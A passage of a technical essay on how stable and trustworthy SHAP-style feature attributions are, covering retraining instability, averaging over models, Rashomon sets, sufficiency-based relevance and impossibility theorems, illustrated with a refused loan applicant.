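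The rule is more useful for small technical changes. Lin and colleagues suggest that attributions should survive quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with less precision, and accurate distillation, which trains a second model to copy the first. Distillation needs more care under marginal removal, because a copy trained only on real data may match the original poorly on impossible inputs. The theorem doesn't cover the path-dependent setting for trees, where the fill-in values depend on the model itself.

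### Checking that the scores depend on the model

Stable scores are useless if they don't depend on the model. Lin and colleagues therefore ran a parameter-randomisation check, which replaces a trained network's parameters with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input. An explanation that reflects what the network learned should become less like the original as more layers are randomised.

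Removal-based attributions passed this check. On the wine data, their correlation with the original scores fell to near zero once the whole network was randomized. For two gradient-based methods, integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input, the correlation stayed around 0.5. The three image datasets gave similar results. This finding rests on the experiment, although Lin and colleagues present it as a consequence of their theorem. The theorem gives only an upper limit on how much attributions change, and a method that gave every feature the same score for every model would satisfy that limit but fail the check.

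Passing is a low bar, and Lin and colleagues note that people have deliberately built models that yield misleading attributions.

### Why one ranking can't match every good model

Ordinary training can produce something close to the duplicate-feature example by accident. *The Attribution Impossibility* turns this into a theorem about three properties of a feature ranking:

- It is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model gives the first a higher score.
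- It is stable if it is the same for every model that training could produce.
- It is complete if it puts one of every two features above the other, with no ties.

These definitions are narrower than the usual ones. "Stable" here allows no change, and "complete" does not mean that the scores add up to the prediction. The scores are global, meaning each is an average of absolute SHAP values over many people.

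The theorem assumes that for two collinear features $j$ and $k$, training can produce one model that scores $j$ higher and another that scores $k$ higher. Suppose a ranking has all three properties. Since it is complete, it must rank one feature above the other, say $j$ above $k$. Since it is stable, it also ranks $j$ above $k$ for the model that scores $k$ higher. But being faithful to that model requires ranking $k$ above $j$, which is a contradiction.

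The proof assistant Lean has checked this argument, which isn't specific to SHAP. The argument is also very simple, as the paper acknowledges, because it rests on the fact that one ranking can't match two different rankings. Its practical importance depends on how often training produces models with different rankings.

The paper uses a symmetry argument. Suppose that swapping two columns of the data would leave its distribution unchanged. Swapping those two inputs in any good model then produces an equally accurate model in which the two features' scores are exchanged. If the training method is not biased toward either column, the two features are equally likely to be ranked in either order.

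This requires the features to be equally important, which correlation alone doesn't guarantee. Correlation isn't strictly necessary either. If the outcome is $x_1 + x_2$ plus noise, with two independent features of equal variance, training can still put either one first. Collinearity makes the problem much worse because a model can move weight between correlated features at little cost in accuracy. For a linear regression on $n$ rows with noise variance $\sigma^2$ and two standardised features, the paper gives

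$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\beta_j-\hat\beta_k) \;\ge\; \frac{2\sigma^2}{n(1-\rho)}.$$

At a correlation of 0.9, this lower limit is ten times as large as it is for independent features, and at 0.99 it is a hundred times as large, so a real difference between the two features is much harder to detect.

The experiments support the need for both conditions. The flip rate is how often retraining reverses the order of two features, and it can't exceed 50%. On a breast cancer dataset, it was 48% for two measurements of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98. It was 2% for another pair, which had a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance. On LendingClub data, a borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order was stable because age mattered about three times as much.

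It is less clear how much two features' true effects must differ for their ranking to survive retraining. Two of the paper's experiments used features with a correlation of 0.9 and true effects that differed by 0.2, but the flip rate was 48% in one and zero in the other. The paper doesn't explain why the rates differ, so its thresholds shouldn't be used as rules.

The paper also argues that rankings for individual people are on average at least as unstable as global ones, because averaging over people reduces noise. But averaging can also shrink the gap between features' scores. If savings score far above loan duration for half of the applicants and far below it for the other half, every applicant's ranking can be stable while the global ranking is nearly tied. A lender that wants to know whether Ben's ranking is stable should therefore test Ben's own scores.

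### Boosting, lasso and random forests

The paper's results for particular types of model rely on assumptions about how the model learns, and they are much less secure than the core theorem, which needs no such assumptions.

Gradient boosting builds trees one after another, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. If the first tree splits on one of two correlated features, it removes much of the information they share, and the paper argues that the first feature keeps an advantage in later trees. The paper assumes that a feature's score is proportional to its number of splits. With $T$ trees, it also assumes that the feature chosen first gets $T/(2-\rho^2)$ splits and each of its correlated partners gets $(1-\rho^2)T/(2-\rho^2)$. Dividing the first by the second gives a score ratio of

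$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}.$$

Lean has checked that this follows from the assumptions, but it can't check that the assumptions describe real boosted trees. The formula gets the direction of the effect right but greatly exaggerates its size. At a correlation of 0.9, it predicts a ratio of 5.26, while the measured ratios of split counts were 1.99 for trees with a single split, 1.30 at depth 3, 1.90 at depth 6 and 2.49 at depth 10.

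Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, tested the mechanism more directly. They simulated groups of five equally important features with a correlation of 0.9. In a single boosted model, importance became more concentrated on one feature as they added trees. When they split the same total number of trees among independent models and averaged the scores, the concentration stayed flat. This is good evidence that building trees in sequence contributes to this concentration.

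Their other comparison is weaker evidence. A single model with about 15,000 trees had less stable rankings than an ordinary tuned model (an average Spearman correlation between repeats of 0.938 against 0.958). But it also predicted worse, and its rankings were less stable even when the features were uncorrelated (0.955 against 0.972), which early splits on correlated features can't explain.

*The Attribution Impossibility* assumes that the lasso keeps one feature from each correlated group and drops the rest, which makes the ratio infinite at any positive correlation. This assumption is reasonable for near-duplicates, but a lasso often keeps both features when their correlation is moderate. The paper gives no experiments for this case.

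Random forests grow their trees independently, so no feature gains an advantage that carries over to later trees. The ratio approaches 1 at a rate of about $1/\sqrt T$ as the number of trees $T$ grows. This makes the scores fairer, but retraining the forest on new data can still easily reverse the order of two nearly equal scores.

Neural networks were the least stable models tested on the breast cancer data. Retraining 20 networks gave flip rates above 10% for 380 of the 435 feature pairs. To measure how much of this was sampling noise, the researchers explained one fixed network 20 times with different background rows. Only 47 pairs were unstable with 50 background rows, and 18 with 200. Most of the instability therefore came from changing the model, although the researchers generally also used a different data split for each training seed.

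### How common the problem is

The paper's most quoted result comes from a survey of 77 public datasets. For each dataset, the researchers trained 20 boosted-tree models with different seeds and looked at every pair of features with a correlation above 0.5. They called a dataset unstable if at least one such pair had a flip rate above 10%. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among the rest.

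A dataset counts toward the 68% if even one pair near the bottom of the ranking is unstable, and a dataset with more features has more pairs that might qualify. The survey therefore didn't measure the share of datasets in which the most important feature changes, although the paper's introduction presents the figure that way. The paper also calls 68% a lower bound, because 20 models will miss many pairs that are only slightly unstable. But errors in the other direction are possible too. A pair that really reverses in 5% of models has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold, so among ten independent pairs like this, there is a 54% chance that at least one will cross it. The survey is good evidence that unstable pairs are common, but it doesn't show how often people receive different main reasons.

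A simulation of loan refusals used 10,000 applications, 25 boosted-tree models and five correlated types of income, such as salary and bonus. Of the 6,602 refused applicants, 43.2% got a different main reason from at least one of the models. The data were artificial and had unusually many interchangeable features, so a lender shouldn't expect the same figure.

Anyone repeating such a test should first check that retraining produces a different model. When XGBoost used every row and column for every tree, which is its default, all 50 seeds gave identical rankings. The paper's sample code changes only the seed, so with default settings it would train 25 copies of the same model and report perfect stability.

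The safest test varies whatever will change in practice. If the lender refits on new applications every quarter, it should test the ranking by retraining on different samples of rows. In the paper's experiment, 50 models trained on different 80% samples had 45 unstable pairs, even with the seed fixed. Any two of those samples share most of their rows, so entirely new data could change the ranking more.

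### Averaging over retrained models

*The Attribution Impossibility* proposes a fix called DASH, which trains $M$ models independently, explains each one and averages the scores. If chance in training determines which of two similar features each model relies on more, averaging tends to cancel these differences. Rerunning the explanation of a single model can't cancel them. In simulations with a correlation of 0.9, the flip rate was 18.7% for a single model, 18.8% for bootstrapped explanations of a single model and 3.7% for averages over 25 models.

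To decide whether the average order of two features is reliable, the paper uses a Z-test. Let $\bar\Delta$ be the average gap between their scores and $\hat\sigma$ the standard deviation of the gap across models. Then

$$Z = \frac{|\bar\Delta|}{\hat\sigma/\sqrt M}.$$

Suppose the lender retrains Ben's model five times, and savings minus loan duration comes to 0.07, −0.03, −0.01, 0.04 and 0.03. The average is 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.04, so $Z = 1.1$. That is below the paper's threshold of 1.96, so the lender can't yet say which feature comes first.

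With only five models, the threshold should be 2.78, as in Ben's earlier audit. If the gaps are normally distributed, a threshold of 1.96 would wrongly separate two truly tied features about 12% of the time.

The paper also misstates what a pass means, claiming that at $Z = 1.96$ or above, retraining reverses the pair at most about 2.5% of the time. According to its own formula, the chance that one retrained model reverses the average order is the cumulative normal probability $\Phi(-Z/\sqrt M)$, which is 35% for $M = 25$ models and $Z = 1.96$. Passing the test shows that the average order is probably right, but one retrained model could still easily reverse it.

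The number of models needed depends on the ratio of the noise to the gap. For a 5% chance that the average has the wrong order,

$$M \ge 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

In Ben's case the noise is twice the gap, so $2.71 \times 4 = 10.84$ and the lender needs 11 models. A single model would give the wrong order 31% of the time. Confirming the order takes more models, about 42 for a 90% chance of passing the test at 1.96. Both model counts rely on estimates from only five models, so the lender should recalculate them after training more.

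Some pairs need many more models. The two tumour measurements with a correlation of 0.98 need about 120, because the gap was only 0.15 times the noise. Their flip rate was still 29.8% when the researchers averaged 25 models. It reached zero at 50, but they had trained only 50 models, so every average of 50 was identical.

Averaging attributions across models retrained with different seeds provides most of the gain in stability. Caraker and colleagues tested a more elaborate version of DASH, which trains 200 models with varied settings, keeps the accurate ones and selects a diverse group of up to 30. In their simulations at a correlation of 0.9, this version and plain averaging both reached a stability of 0.977. On the breast cancer data, the elaborate version reached 0.925, plain averaging about 0.86 and a single tuned model 0.376. An analyst can reasonably start with plain averaging and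 try the elaborate version only if the rankings still change.

Neither version removes the variation from the data. When Caraker and colleagues varied the dataset and the training seed separately, averaging cut the variation due to the seed by 86% but that due to the data by only 31%. A lender that averages 25 models trained on this year's applications may still get a different ranking when it retrains on next year's.

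### What averaging costs

The first drawback is that some features have to be ranked as tied. In theory, averaging across models gives interchangeable features equal scores, but with a finite number of models the averages will almost never be exactly equal. Software that sorts them will still print a complete ranking, so the analyst has to mark features as tied when the test fails to separate them.

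The other drawback is more serious for someone like Ben, because the average may not describe any model that anyone uses. In the duplicate-feature example, averaging the two models' scores gives $(2.5, 2.5)$. If the lender uses $f = 5x_1$, this gives half of the credit to a feature that has no effect on its decisions. *The Attribution Impossibility* recommends reporting the single model's scores, with a warning, when the purpose is to debug a deployed model. The same reasoning applies to Ben's refusal, because one particular model refused him, and what he can change about his result depends on that model.

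A lender can avoid this problem by deploying the mean prediction of $M$ models. The average of the models' SHAP values is then exactly the explanation of the deployed model, because Shapley values are linear in the model's output. This holds only if the SHAP values are all computed with the same background data and explain the same quantity that the lender averages. It fails, for example, if the lender averages probabilities but explains log-odds. It also fails if the lender averages absolute SHAP values. If a feature scores 0.1 in one model and −0.1 in another, the mean absolute score is 0.1, but its score in the combined model is zero.

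For importance measures based on the model's error, averaging the scores of separate models differs from explaining the averaged model, even without absolute values. Suppose the true value is 10 and two models predict 8 and 12. Their squared errors average 4, but the averaged model predicts 10 and has no error. Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026) show in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* that the error in such importance scores depends mainly on how far the model's predictions fall short of the best possible ones. Averaging the predictions first reduces that shortfall, but averaging the scores does not. The researchers confirmed on benchmarks and on a large study of blood proteins that explaining the averaged model was more accurate.

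Paillard and colleagues recommend averaging models trained separately. Caraker and colleagues say that their results challenge this advice, because a single ensemble did not make rankings stable in their tests. That ensemble was one boosted model with 2,000 trees, built in sequence, so the experiment didn't test averaging separately trained models, and the two findings are compatible. Deploying an average requires running all $M$ models for every prediction, and some lenders will not want to maintain that many.

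### Conditional removal and grouping

Conditional removal gave both models in the duplicate-feature example the same scores, so it looks like a cheaper fix. It works less well when the correlation isn't perfect. Let $f = ax_1 + bx_2$, where the features are jointly Gaussian with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $r$. At $(1,1)$, the gap between the two scores is

$$\phi_1 - \phi_2 = \begin{cases} a-b & \text{with marginal removal}\\ (1-r)(a-b) & \text{with conditional removal.}\end{cases}$$

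The gap between the two features' scores is smaller under conditional removal than under marginal removal, but it always has the same sign. At $r = 0.9$, the model $5x_1$ gives the two features conditional scores of $(2.75, 2.25)$, and $5x_2$ gives them $(2.25, 2.75)$. Retraining therefore changes the scores much less than it does under marginal removal, but at this input it reverses their order just as often.

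*The Attribution Impossibility* uses a symmetry argument to reach a similar conclusion. If two features have equal effects and equivalent causal roles, conditional scores can also rank them in either order. Exact duplicates are an exception, because they always get equal conditional scores. The paper's experiments didn't test conditional scores, because they used the SHAP library's interventional mode, which removes features marginally.

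Grouping is often more useful. The analyst treats two near-duplicates as one feature and removes or keeps them together, rather than asking which matters more. In the duplicate-feature example, the group scores 5 under both models. Filling in the whole group from a single background row preserves the relationship between its members, so it avoids impossible inputs such as $(1,0)$. If the groups and any ungrouped features are all independent, every filled-in input is realistic. Two models that agree on real data must then give each group the same score, even under marginal removal.

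A group's score can differ from the sum of its members' scores. For $f = x_1x_2x_3$ at $(1,1,1)$, with a baseline of zeros, each feature scores 1/3, so the scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$ add up to 2/3. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are treated as a single feature, that group and $x_3$ each score 1/2, because neither has any effect without the other. *The Attribution Impossibility* recommends reporting the group's total, so anyone who follows it needs to state whether they added the members' scores or scored the group as a single feature.

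Grouping also requires a correlation cut-off. The paper's survey used 0.5, while its German Credit example used 0.3. Any cut-off can be awkward when features are correlated in a chain, for example when income is correlated with savings, and savings with age, but income and age are nearly unrelated. The analyst should define the groups from knowledge of the data, before seeing the scores, and keep them fixed when retraining.

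Grouping features makes sense when they measure the same thing, such as six months of credit card bills. It is less helpful when an applicant could change one feature without changing the others. If the lender tells Ben that "income and debts" were the main reason, he won't know which to work on, so the lender should also test changes to each of them on the deployed model.

### Looking across all the near-optimal models

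Retraining produces only the models that one training procedure tends to find. Some researchers instead try to examine the Rashomon set, which contains every model of a given type whose accuracy is close to the best. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) reviews the main ways of using this set. Researchers can report the range of a feature's importance across the set, its full distribution, or only the comparisons on which the models agree.

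For some types of model, software can now list thousands of near-optimal models. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compares feature rankings based on the best tree with rankings based on 10,000 near-optimal trees. It measures agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of feature pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order.

| Dataset | Best tree against 10,000 trees | 100 trees against 10,000 trees |
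|---|---|---|
| Bank | −0.22 | 0.64 |
| Anneal | 0.02 | 0.59 |
| Breast | 0.69 | 0.91 |

On the bank data, the best tree's ranking was closer to the reverse of the larger set's ranking than to the ranking itself. A hundred trees approximated the larger set's ranking much better and had the same top five features on all three of these datasets. Importance was measured by how much worse the set of trees performed when a feature was unavailable, not by SHAP, so the figures don't predict how much SHAP rankings would change.

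*From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) describes 1,000 near-optimal logistic regressions, each using at most ten of 1,000 features. Neighbouring features were strongly correlated. Feature 599 often replaced feature 600, and the two had similar importance across all the models. Someone who saw only the best model could easily have concluded that one of them was irrelevant.

*Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) ranks one feature above another only when all the near-optimal models agree, so some pairs have no ranking. Like averaging with ties, this partial order avoids the impossibility theorem by giving up completeness, but it is stricter. An average can rank savings above another feature even if a third of the models disagree, while the partial order leaves that pair unranked.

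Both the Rashomon set and the partial order depend on how much loss of accuracy the analyst accepts. A looser limit admits more models and leaves fewer pairs of features that every model ranks in the same order. Checking too few models can also miss reversals. If one model in 100 reverses a pair, a random sample of 25 models will contain no reversal 78% of the time.

A scientist looking for genes to study has good reason to examine the whole set of models, because any of them could be close to the truth. A lender preparing for its next refit mainly needs to know what its own training procedure will produce, so retraining on fresh samples of applications is a more relevant test.

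## Checking whether a stable ranking is also right

A ranking can pass every test so far and still mislead its reader. Suppose Ben's top features stay the same with new seeds, larger backgrounds, slightly different applications and retrained models. They still may not be the features that guaranteed his refusal, and changing them may not affect it.

### A decisive feature with a score of zero

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example small enough to work by hand. The model is a regression tree with two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each either 0 or 1. It outputs 1 whenever $x_1 = 1$. When $x_1 = 0$, it outputs −0.5 if $x_2 = 0$ and 1.5 if $x_2 = 1$. The task is to explain the output at $(1,1)$, with all four inputs equally common in the data.

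| Known features | Possible inputs | Coalition value |
|---|---|---|
| None | All four | 3/4 |
| $x_1$ | $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ | 1 |
| $x_2$ | $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ | 5/4 |
| Both | $(1,1)$ | 1 |

Averaging over the two orders gives

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\left(1-\tfrac34\right)+\tfrac12\left(1-\tfrac54\right)=0, \qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12\left(\tfrac54-\tfrac34\right)+\tfrac12(1-1)=\tfrac14.$$

SHAP therefore ranks $x_2$ first and gives $x_1$ a score of zero. Yet as long as $x_1$ stays at 1, the output is 1 for any value of $x_2$. These scores are exact, so every rerun gives the same ranking. The features are independent, so marginal and conditional removal also give the same scores.

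The score is zero because $x_1$ raises the output by 0.25 when it enters first and lowers it by 0.25 when it enters second. The scores for individual baselines also cancel. $x_1$ scores 0.5 with $(0,0)$ as the baseline, −0.5 with $(0,1)$, and zero with each of the other two inputs. An analyst who keeps the scores for each background row, and not just their average, can spot this cancellation.

### Features that guarantee the prediction

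To make precise the sense in which $x_1$ decides the output, Létoffé and colleagues use a definition from logic. A set of features $S$ is sufficient if fixing those features at their actual values guarantees the prediction:

$$|f(x') - f(x)| \le t \quad \text{for every possible input } x' \text{ with } x'_S = x_S.$$

Here $t$ is the largest change in output that the user is willing to ignore, and it can be zero. For a classifier, the condition is that the predicted class stays the same. An abductive explanation is a sufficient set that is no longer sufficient if any one of its features is removed. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation and irrelevant otherwise.

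In the tree, $\{x_1\}$ is the only abductive explanation, so $x_1$ is relevant and $x_2$ is not. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) proves that any feature irrelevant under this definition is also irrelevant when only the smallest sufficient sets count, so switching to those sets does not defend SHAP.

Leave-one-out does better on this example, giving $x_1$ a score of −0.25 and $x_2$ a score of 0. With $t = 0$ it always gives an irrelevant feature a score of zero, because the other features already guarantee the output. But it can also give zero to relevant features, as it did when the model used the larger of two equal inputs.

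The first papers, starting with *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), used classifiers, so their examples could be criticized for treating class labels as numbers. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) answer this objection in several ways in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*. They prove that for any number of features from four upwards, there are classifiers with yes-or-no inputs and outputs in which an irrelevant feature has the largest score. For regression, they replace the tree's outputs of −0.5 and 1.5 with $1-6a$ and $1+2a$. The irrelevant feature then scores $a$, which can be arbitrarily large, while the other feature scores 0.

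They also build a continuous model with a finite Lipschitz constant. One version, for two features between 0 and 2, simplifies to

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\begin{cases} x_1 & x_1\le 1,\ x_2\le 1\\ 2x_1-1 & x_1\ge 1,\ x_2\le 1\\ x_1+7(x_1-1)(x_2-1) & x_1\le 1,\ x_2\ge 1\\ 2x_1-1-(x_1-1)(x_2-1) & x_1\ge 1,\ x_2\ge 1.\end{cases}$$

Every line equals 1 when $x_1 = 1$. If all inputs in the square are equally likely, the coalition values at $(1,1)$ are again 3/4, 1, 5/4 and 1, so the scores are again 0 and 0.25. Lin and colleagues' theorem on small input changes applies to this model, and the scores change gradually around $(1,1)$, but the decisive feature still scores zero. Létoffé and colleagues also sketch how to smooth the model's creases to give it any chosen number of derivatives, with the same result.

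### Shapley values of a different function

The Shapley formula itself isn't at fault in these examples, and Létoffé and colleagues keep it. They change the coalition values that go into it:

$$v(S)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } S \text{ is sufficient}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For the tree, $v(\{1\})$ and $v(\{1,2\})$ are 1 and the other two values are 0, so the scores are $(1,0)$.

With these coalition values, a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. Adding a feature to a sufficient set can't make the set insufficient, so no contribution is negative and contributions can't cancel out. If adding feature $i$ makes an insufficient set sufficient, some abductive explanation within the larger set must contain $i$. An irrelevant feature therefore never contributes, and a relevant one contributes at least once.

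Checking sufficiency is the hard part because the condition covers every possible input. The check is quick for some types of model but not for complex ones. A program called nuSHAP therefore checks the condition only on a sample of inputs, which can come from the training data or from running the model on new inputs. It then estimates the scores by adding features in random orders.

Using the training data this way can give badly wrong results. If no other applicant has exactly the same savings as Ben, the data contain no counterexample to the claim that his savings alone guarantee a refusal. If all of his values are unique, each feature counts as sufficient on its own and they all get the same score. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem when they estimated conditional scores by exact matching. The sample needs to contain many inputs that keep some of Ben's values and change the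 others.

Létoffé and colleagues compared the rankings from nuSHAP and SHAP on ten tabular datasets and on MNIST, computing both from the inputs that SHAP had sampled. They measured rank-biased overlap for the top five features, with weights that halve with each place down the ranking. The average overlap ranged from zero on MNIST to 0.84 for a decision tree on the iris dataset. For three boosted-tree models, it was between 0.05 and 0.43, depending on the dataset and on whether the researchers ranked SHAP scores by signed or absolute value.

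Their conclusion that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two programs' results is too strong. The score of 0.84 on Iris is substantial agreement, since two random rankings of its four features would average about 0.41. Ties may also have lowered some of the scores, because nuSHAP gives every irrelevant feature exactly zero. If fewer than five features are relevant, the software has to fill the remaining places arbitrarily. The experiment shows that the two methods often produce very different lists, but it doesn't show which list is more useful.

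### What the counterexamples prove

A defender of SHAP can reply that it measures average effects, not guarantees. Its scores divide up the gap between the model's output and its average output, which in the tree is $1 - 0.75 = 0.25$. Someone who knows nothing about the input and then learns that $x_2 = 1$ should raise their estimate from 0.75 to 1.25. Learning that $x_1 = 1$ raises the estimate by 0.25 if it comes first and lowers it by 0.25 if it comes second, so the correct average is zero.

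This is a good answer to the most sweeping criticism. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) argues that if Shapley values can be proved to order features inadequately, nobody should trust them for explanation. But Létoffé and colleagues call a score misleading when it conflicts with relevance, so they prove that average effects and relevance can differ, which doesn't settle which of the two a user should care about.

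The critics' argument is stronger when it concerns how people read the scores. If a lender told an applicant that $x_1$ had no influence on the result, most people would call that false, because changing $x_1$ is the only way to change the output. More sampling would not correct the score. So a SHAP score of zero is never enough to conclude that a feature didn't matter. It is less clear how often such misleading scores occur in practice, because the proofs rely on models built for the purpose. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* also reports them for publicly available classifiers, but describes those experiments as initial.

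One problem with relevance is that it accounts for how much a feature matters only through the tolerance $t$. For example, $f = 2x_1 + x_2$ equals 3 at $(1,1)$, and each feature can be 0 or 1. With $t = 0.5$, both features must be fixed to keep the output within $t$ of 3, so each scores 0.5. With $t = 1$, fixing $x_1$ is enough, and the scores are $(1,0)$. The user's choice of tolerance therefore determines whether the features tie.

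A small change in the input can also change which features count as relevant. In the continuous model above with $t = 0.2$, moving $x_1$ from 1 to 0.97 lets the output vary by up to 0.21 as $x_2$ changes. This exceeds $t$, so fixing $x_1$ no longer guarantees the output. The sufficiency-based scores jump from $(1,0)$ to $(0.5,0.5)$, while the SHAP scores move only from $(0,0.25)$ to about $(-0.06,0.28)$. An analyst who switches to sufficiency-based scores to avoid SHAP's errors would need to repeat the tests for small input changes.

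Sufficiency is better for telling an applicant which facts settled the decision, but SHAP is still the natural choice for splitting a prediction into amounts that add up.

### Why scores may not reveal nearby behaviour

Applicants often also want to know what would happen if one of their features changed a little. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a SHAP score may be no better than a guess at predicting this. This theorem applies to a single finished model, whereas the impossibility theorem about collinear features concerned many retrained models.

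The theorem covers methods with two properties:

- A method is complete if its scores always add up to $f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$, the gap between the model's output and its average over the background data.
- A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of one-feature functions, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, feature $j$ gets the score it would get if $f_j$ were the whole model.

SHAP with marginal removal has both properties. So does integrated gradients, a method that adds up the model's gradients along a path from a baseline to the input. For a sum of one-feature functions, the two properties together leave only one possible score:

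$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)].$$

The average on the right depends on the model's behaviour at all the background values, many of which may be far from the applicant's own.

Suppose Ben's savings are 0 on a standardised scale, and he wants to know what happens between −0.2 and 0.2. Half of the background rows have savings of −1 and half have savings of 1. Consider two models that use only savings, each made of two straight lines:

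| Model | Output at −1 | Peak | Output at 1 | Direction near 0 | Score at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 0.2, at savings of 0.2 | −1 | Rising | 1 |
| B | −1 | 0.2, at savings of −0.2 | −1 | Falling | 1 |

Both models output 0 for Ben and average −1 over the background, so his savings score 1 in both. A little more money would raise A's output and lower B's, so the score can't be used to tell which way the output would move. Models can also behave the same near a point but have different scores there. The straight line $f = x_1$ matches A everywhere between −0.2 and 0.2, but its score at 0 is zero.

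The general proof uses the same trick. Whatever the model does inside the range of interest, a straight line outside it can be tilted until the background average produces any chosen score. This requires some background values outside the range and a type of model flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside the range with straight lines outside it (the theorem's richness condition). Large enough neural networks built from ReLU units, which compute functions made of straight pieces, meet this condition.

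To state the result exactly, suppose a user looks only at the scores and decides whether the model is rising or falling near $x$. Let $p$ be the user's lowest chance of being right over all the rising models, and $q$ the lowest chance over all the falling ones. Then

$$p + q \le 1.$$

No rule based on the scores is guaranteed to do better than a coin toss, which achieves $p = q = 0.5$. The same holds for any other pair of nearby behaviours, such as changing and staying flat.

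Switching to leave-one-out or the Banzhaf value doesn't avoid the problem. Neither is complete in general, but with baseline or marginal removal, both give the same scores as SHAP when the model is a sum of one-feature functions. The proof needs only models of this form. The theorem doesn't cover conditional removal, although Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for it.

### How bad the problem is for trained models

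The theorem concerns the worst case, and ordinary training might rarely produce pairs like A and B. Bilodeau and colleagues give two kinds of evidence that the problem is wider. First, they study curves of the form $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a bell curve. They prove that, for certain backgrounds, the sign of the score at $x = 1$ differs from the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time.

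They also trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and explained 20 test examples per dataset. To find the true local behaviour, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and ran the model again. They then used the attribution scores to predict whether raising the feature would raise the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on the images.

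The first of these tests is unfair to SHAP because it assumes that a high positive score means raising the feature raises the output. Even for a linear model, that rule would be right only about half the time, because the sign of a SHAP score reverses when the feature's value is below average. Dividing each score by the feature's distance from its average would recover the coefficient exactly. The sensitivity test doesn't have this flaw because it uses only the size of the scores, so SHAP's poor result there is stronger evidence.

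LIME's good results also don't carry over to its default settings for tabular data. Bilodeau and colleagues fitted LIME to points very close to the input and didn't bin the features, which makes it much like a gradient.

### Ways around the theorem

One way to avoid the theorem is to use a less flexible model. If the model is linear, you can read the answer from the coefficients. A lender can also require that its model's predicted risk never rise with savings. This rules out both A and B, and Ben then knows without an explanation that more savings can't raise his predicted risk. Limiting the model's steepness isn't enough, because neither A nor B has a slope steeper than 1.5 in either direction.

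Another option is to ask only about very small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient reliably shows whether a model is sensitive to a feature if the change is small enough. How small depends on the model, so this may not help someone who wants to know how another $500 in savings would change the prediction.

The most general solution is to run the model on the changed input. For a single proposed change, that takes one run. To find out whether any change within a range matters, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest trying $n$ random values. If the model has Lipschitz constant $L$, the range has width $w$ and the user cares about changes of at least $\varepsilon$, they put the chance of detecting one at

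$$1 - \left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{Lw}\right)^n.$$

With $L = 1$, $w = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five runs give a 92% chance. The formula slightly overstates this chance, because it assumes that the largest change isn't at the edge of the range. For one feature, evenly spaced values are better than random ones. Four of them, at the centres of four equal parts of the range, are certain to reveal a change of 0.01, because every point in the range is within 0.00625 of one of them.

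Direct tests take many more runs when several features change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs, and the number can be far higher if the largest change is in a corner of the range. A ranking can still help in choosing which few features to test. But a feature with a score near zero might still be worth including if an applicant could easily change it.

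### Restoring the other features

Another check is to keep only the top-ranked features, blank out the rest, and restore them a few at a time. If the selected features support the prediction, the output should stay the same as the others are restored. In the regression tree, with blanks set to zero, keeping only $x_2$ gives 1.5, and restoring $x_1$ changes the output to 1. Keeping only $x_1$ gives 1, and restoring $x_2$ changes nothing. So $x_1$ does better on this check than $x_2$, although SHAP ranked $x_1$ last.

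This test is easier to pass than the one for an abductive explanation, because each unselected feature is either blank or at its actual value. There can still be too many combinations to try. If a picture is divided into 64 patches and 16 are selected, each of the other 48 can be blank or restored, which gives $2^{48}$ combinations.

Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, avoid trying them all by changing the classifier. Their smoothed version works as follows:

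1. Make random copies of the input in which each feature survives with probability $\lambda$ and is otherwise blank.
2. Run the original classifier on every copy.
3. Average the predicted probabilities.

Suppose we restore $r$ features to a partly blank input. In any random copy, the restored features make a difference only if at least one of them survives, which has a probability of at most $\lambda r$. No predicted probability can therefore change by more than $\lambda r$. If the most likely class has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up has $p_B$, the prediction can't change as long as

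$$r \le \frac{p_A-p_B}{2\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 1/8$ and probabilities of 0.75 and 0.15, the limit is 2.4, so restoring any two features is safe. The largest possible limit is $1/(2\lambda)$, which is only four features here.

The proof doesn't require the features to be kept independently of each other, and Xue and colleagues use this to save time. They give each feature a fixed offset, add the same random number to all the offsets, and keep the features whose totals fall below $\lambda$ after wrapping around at 1. If the random number has 64 possible values, there are only 64 different copies, so 64 runs give the exact average.

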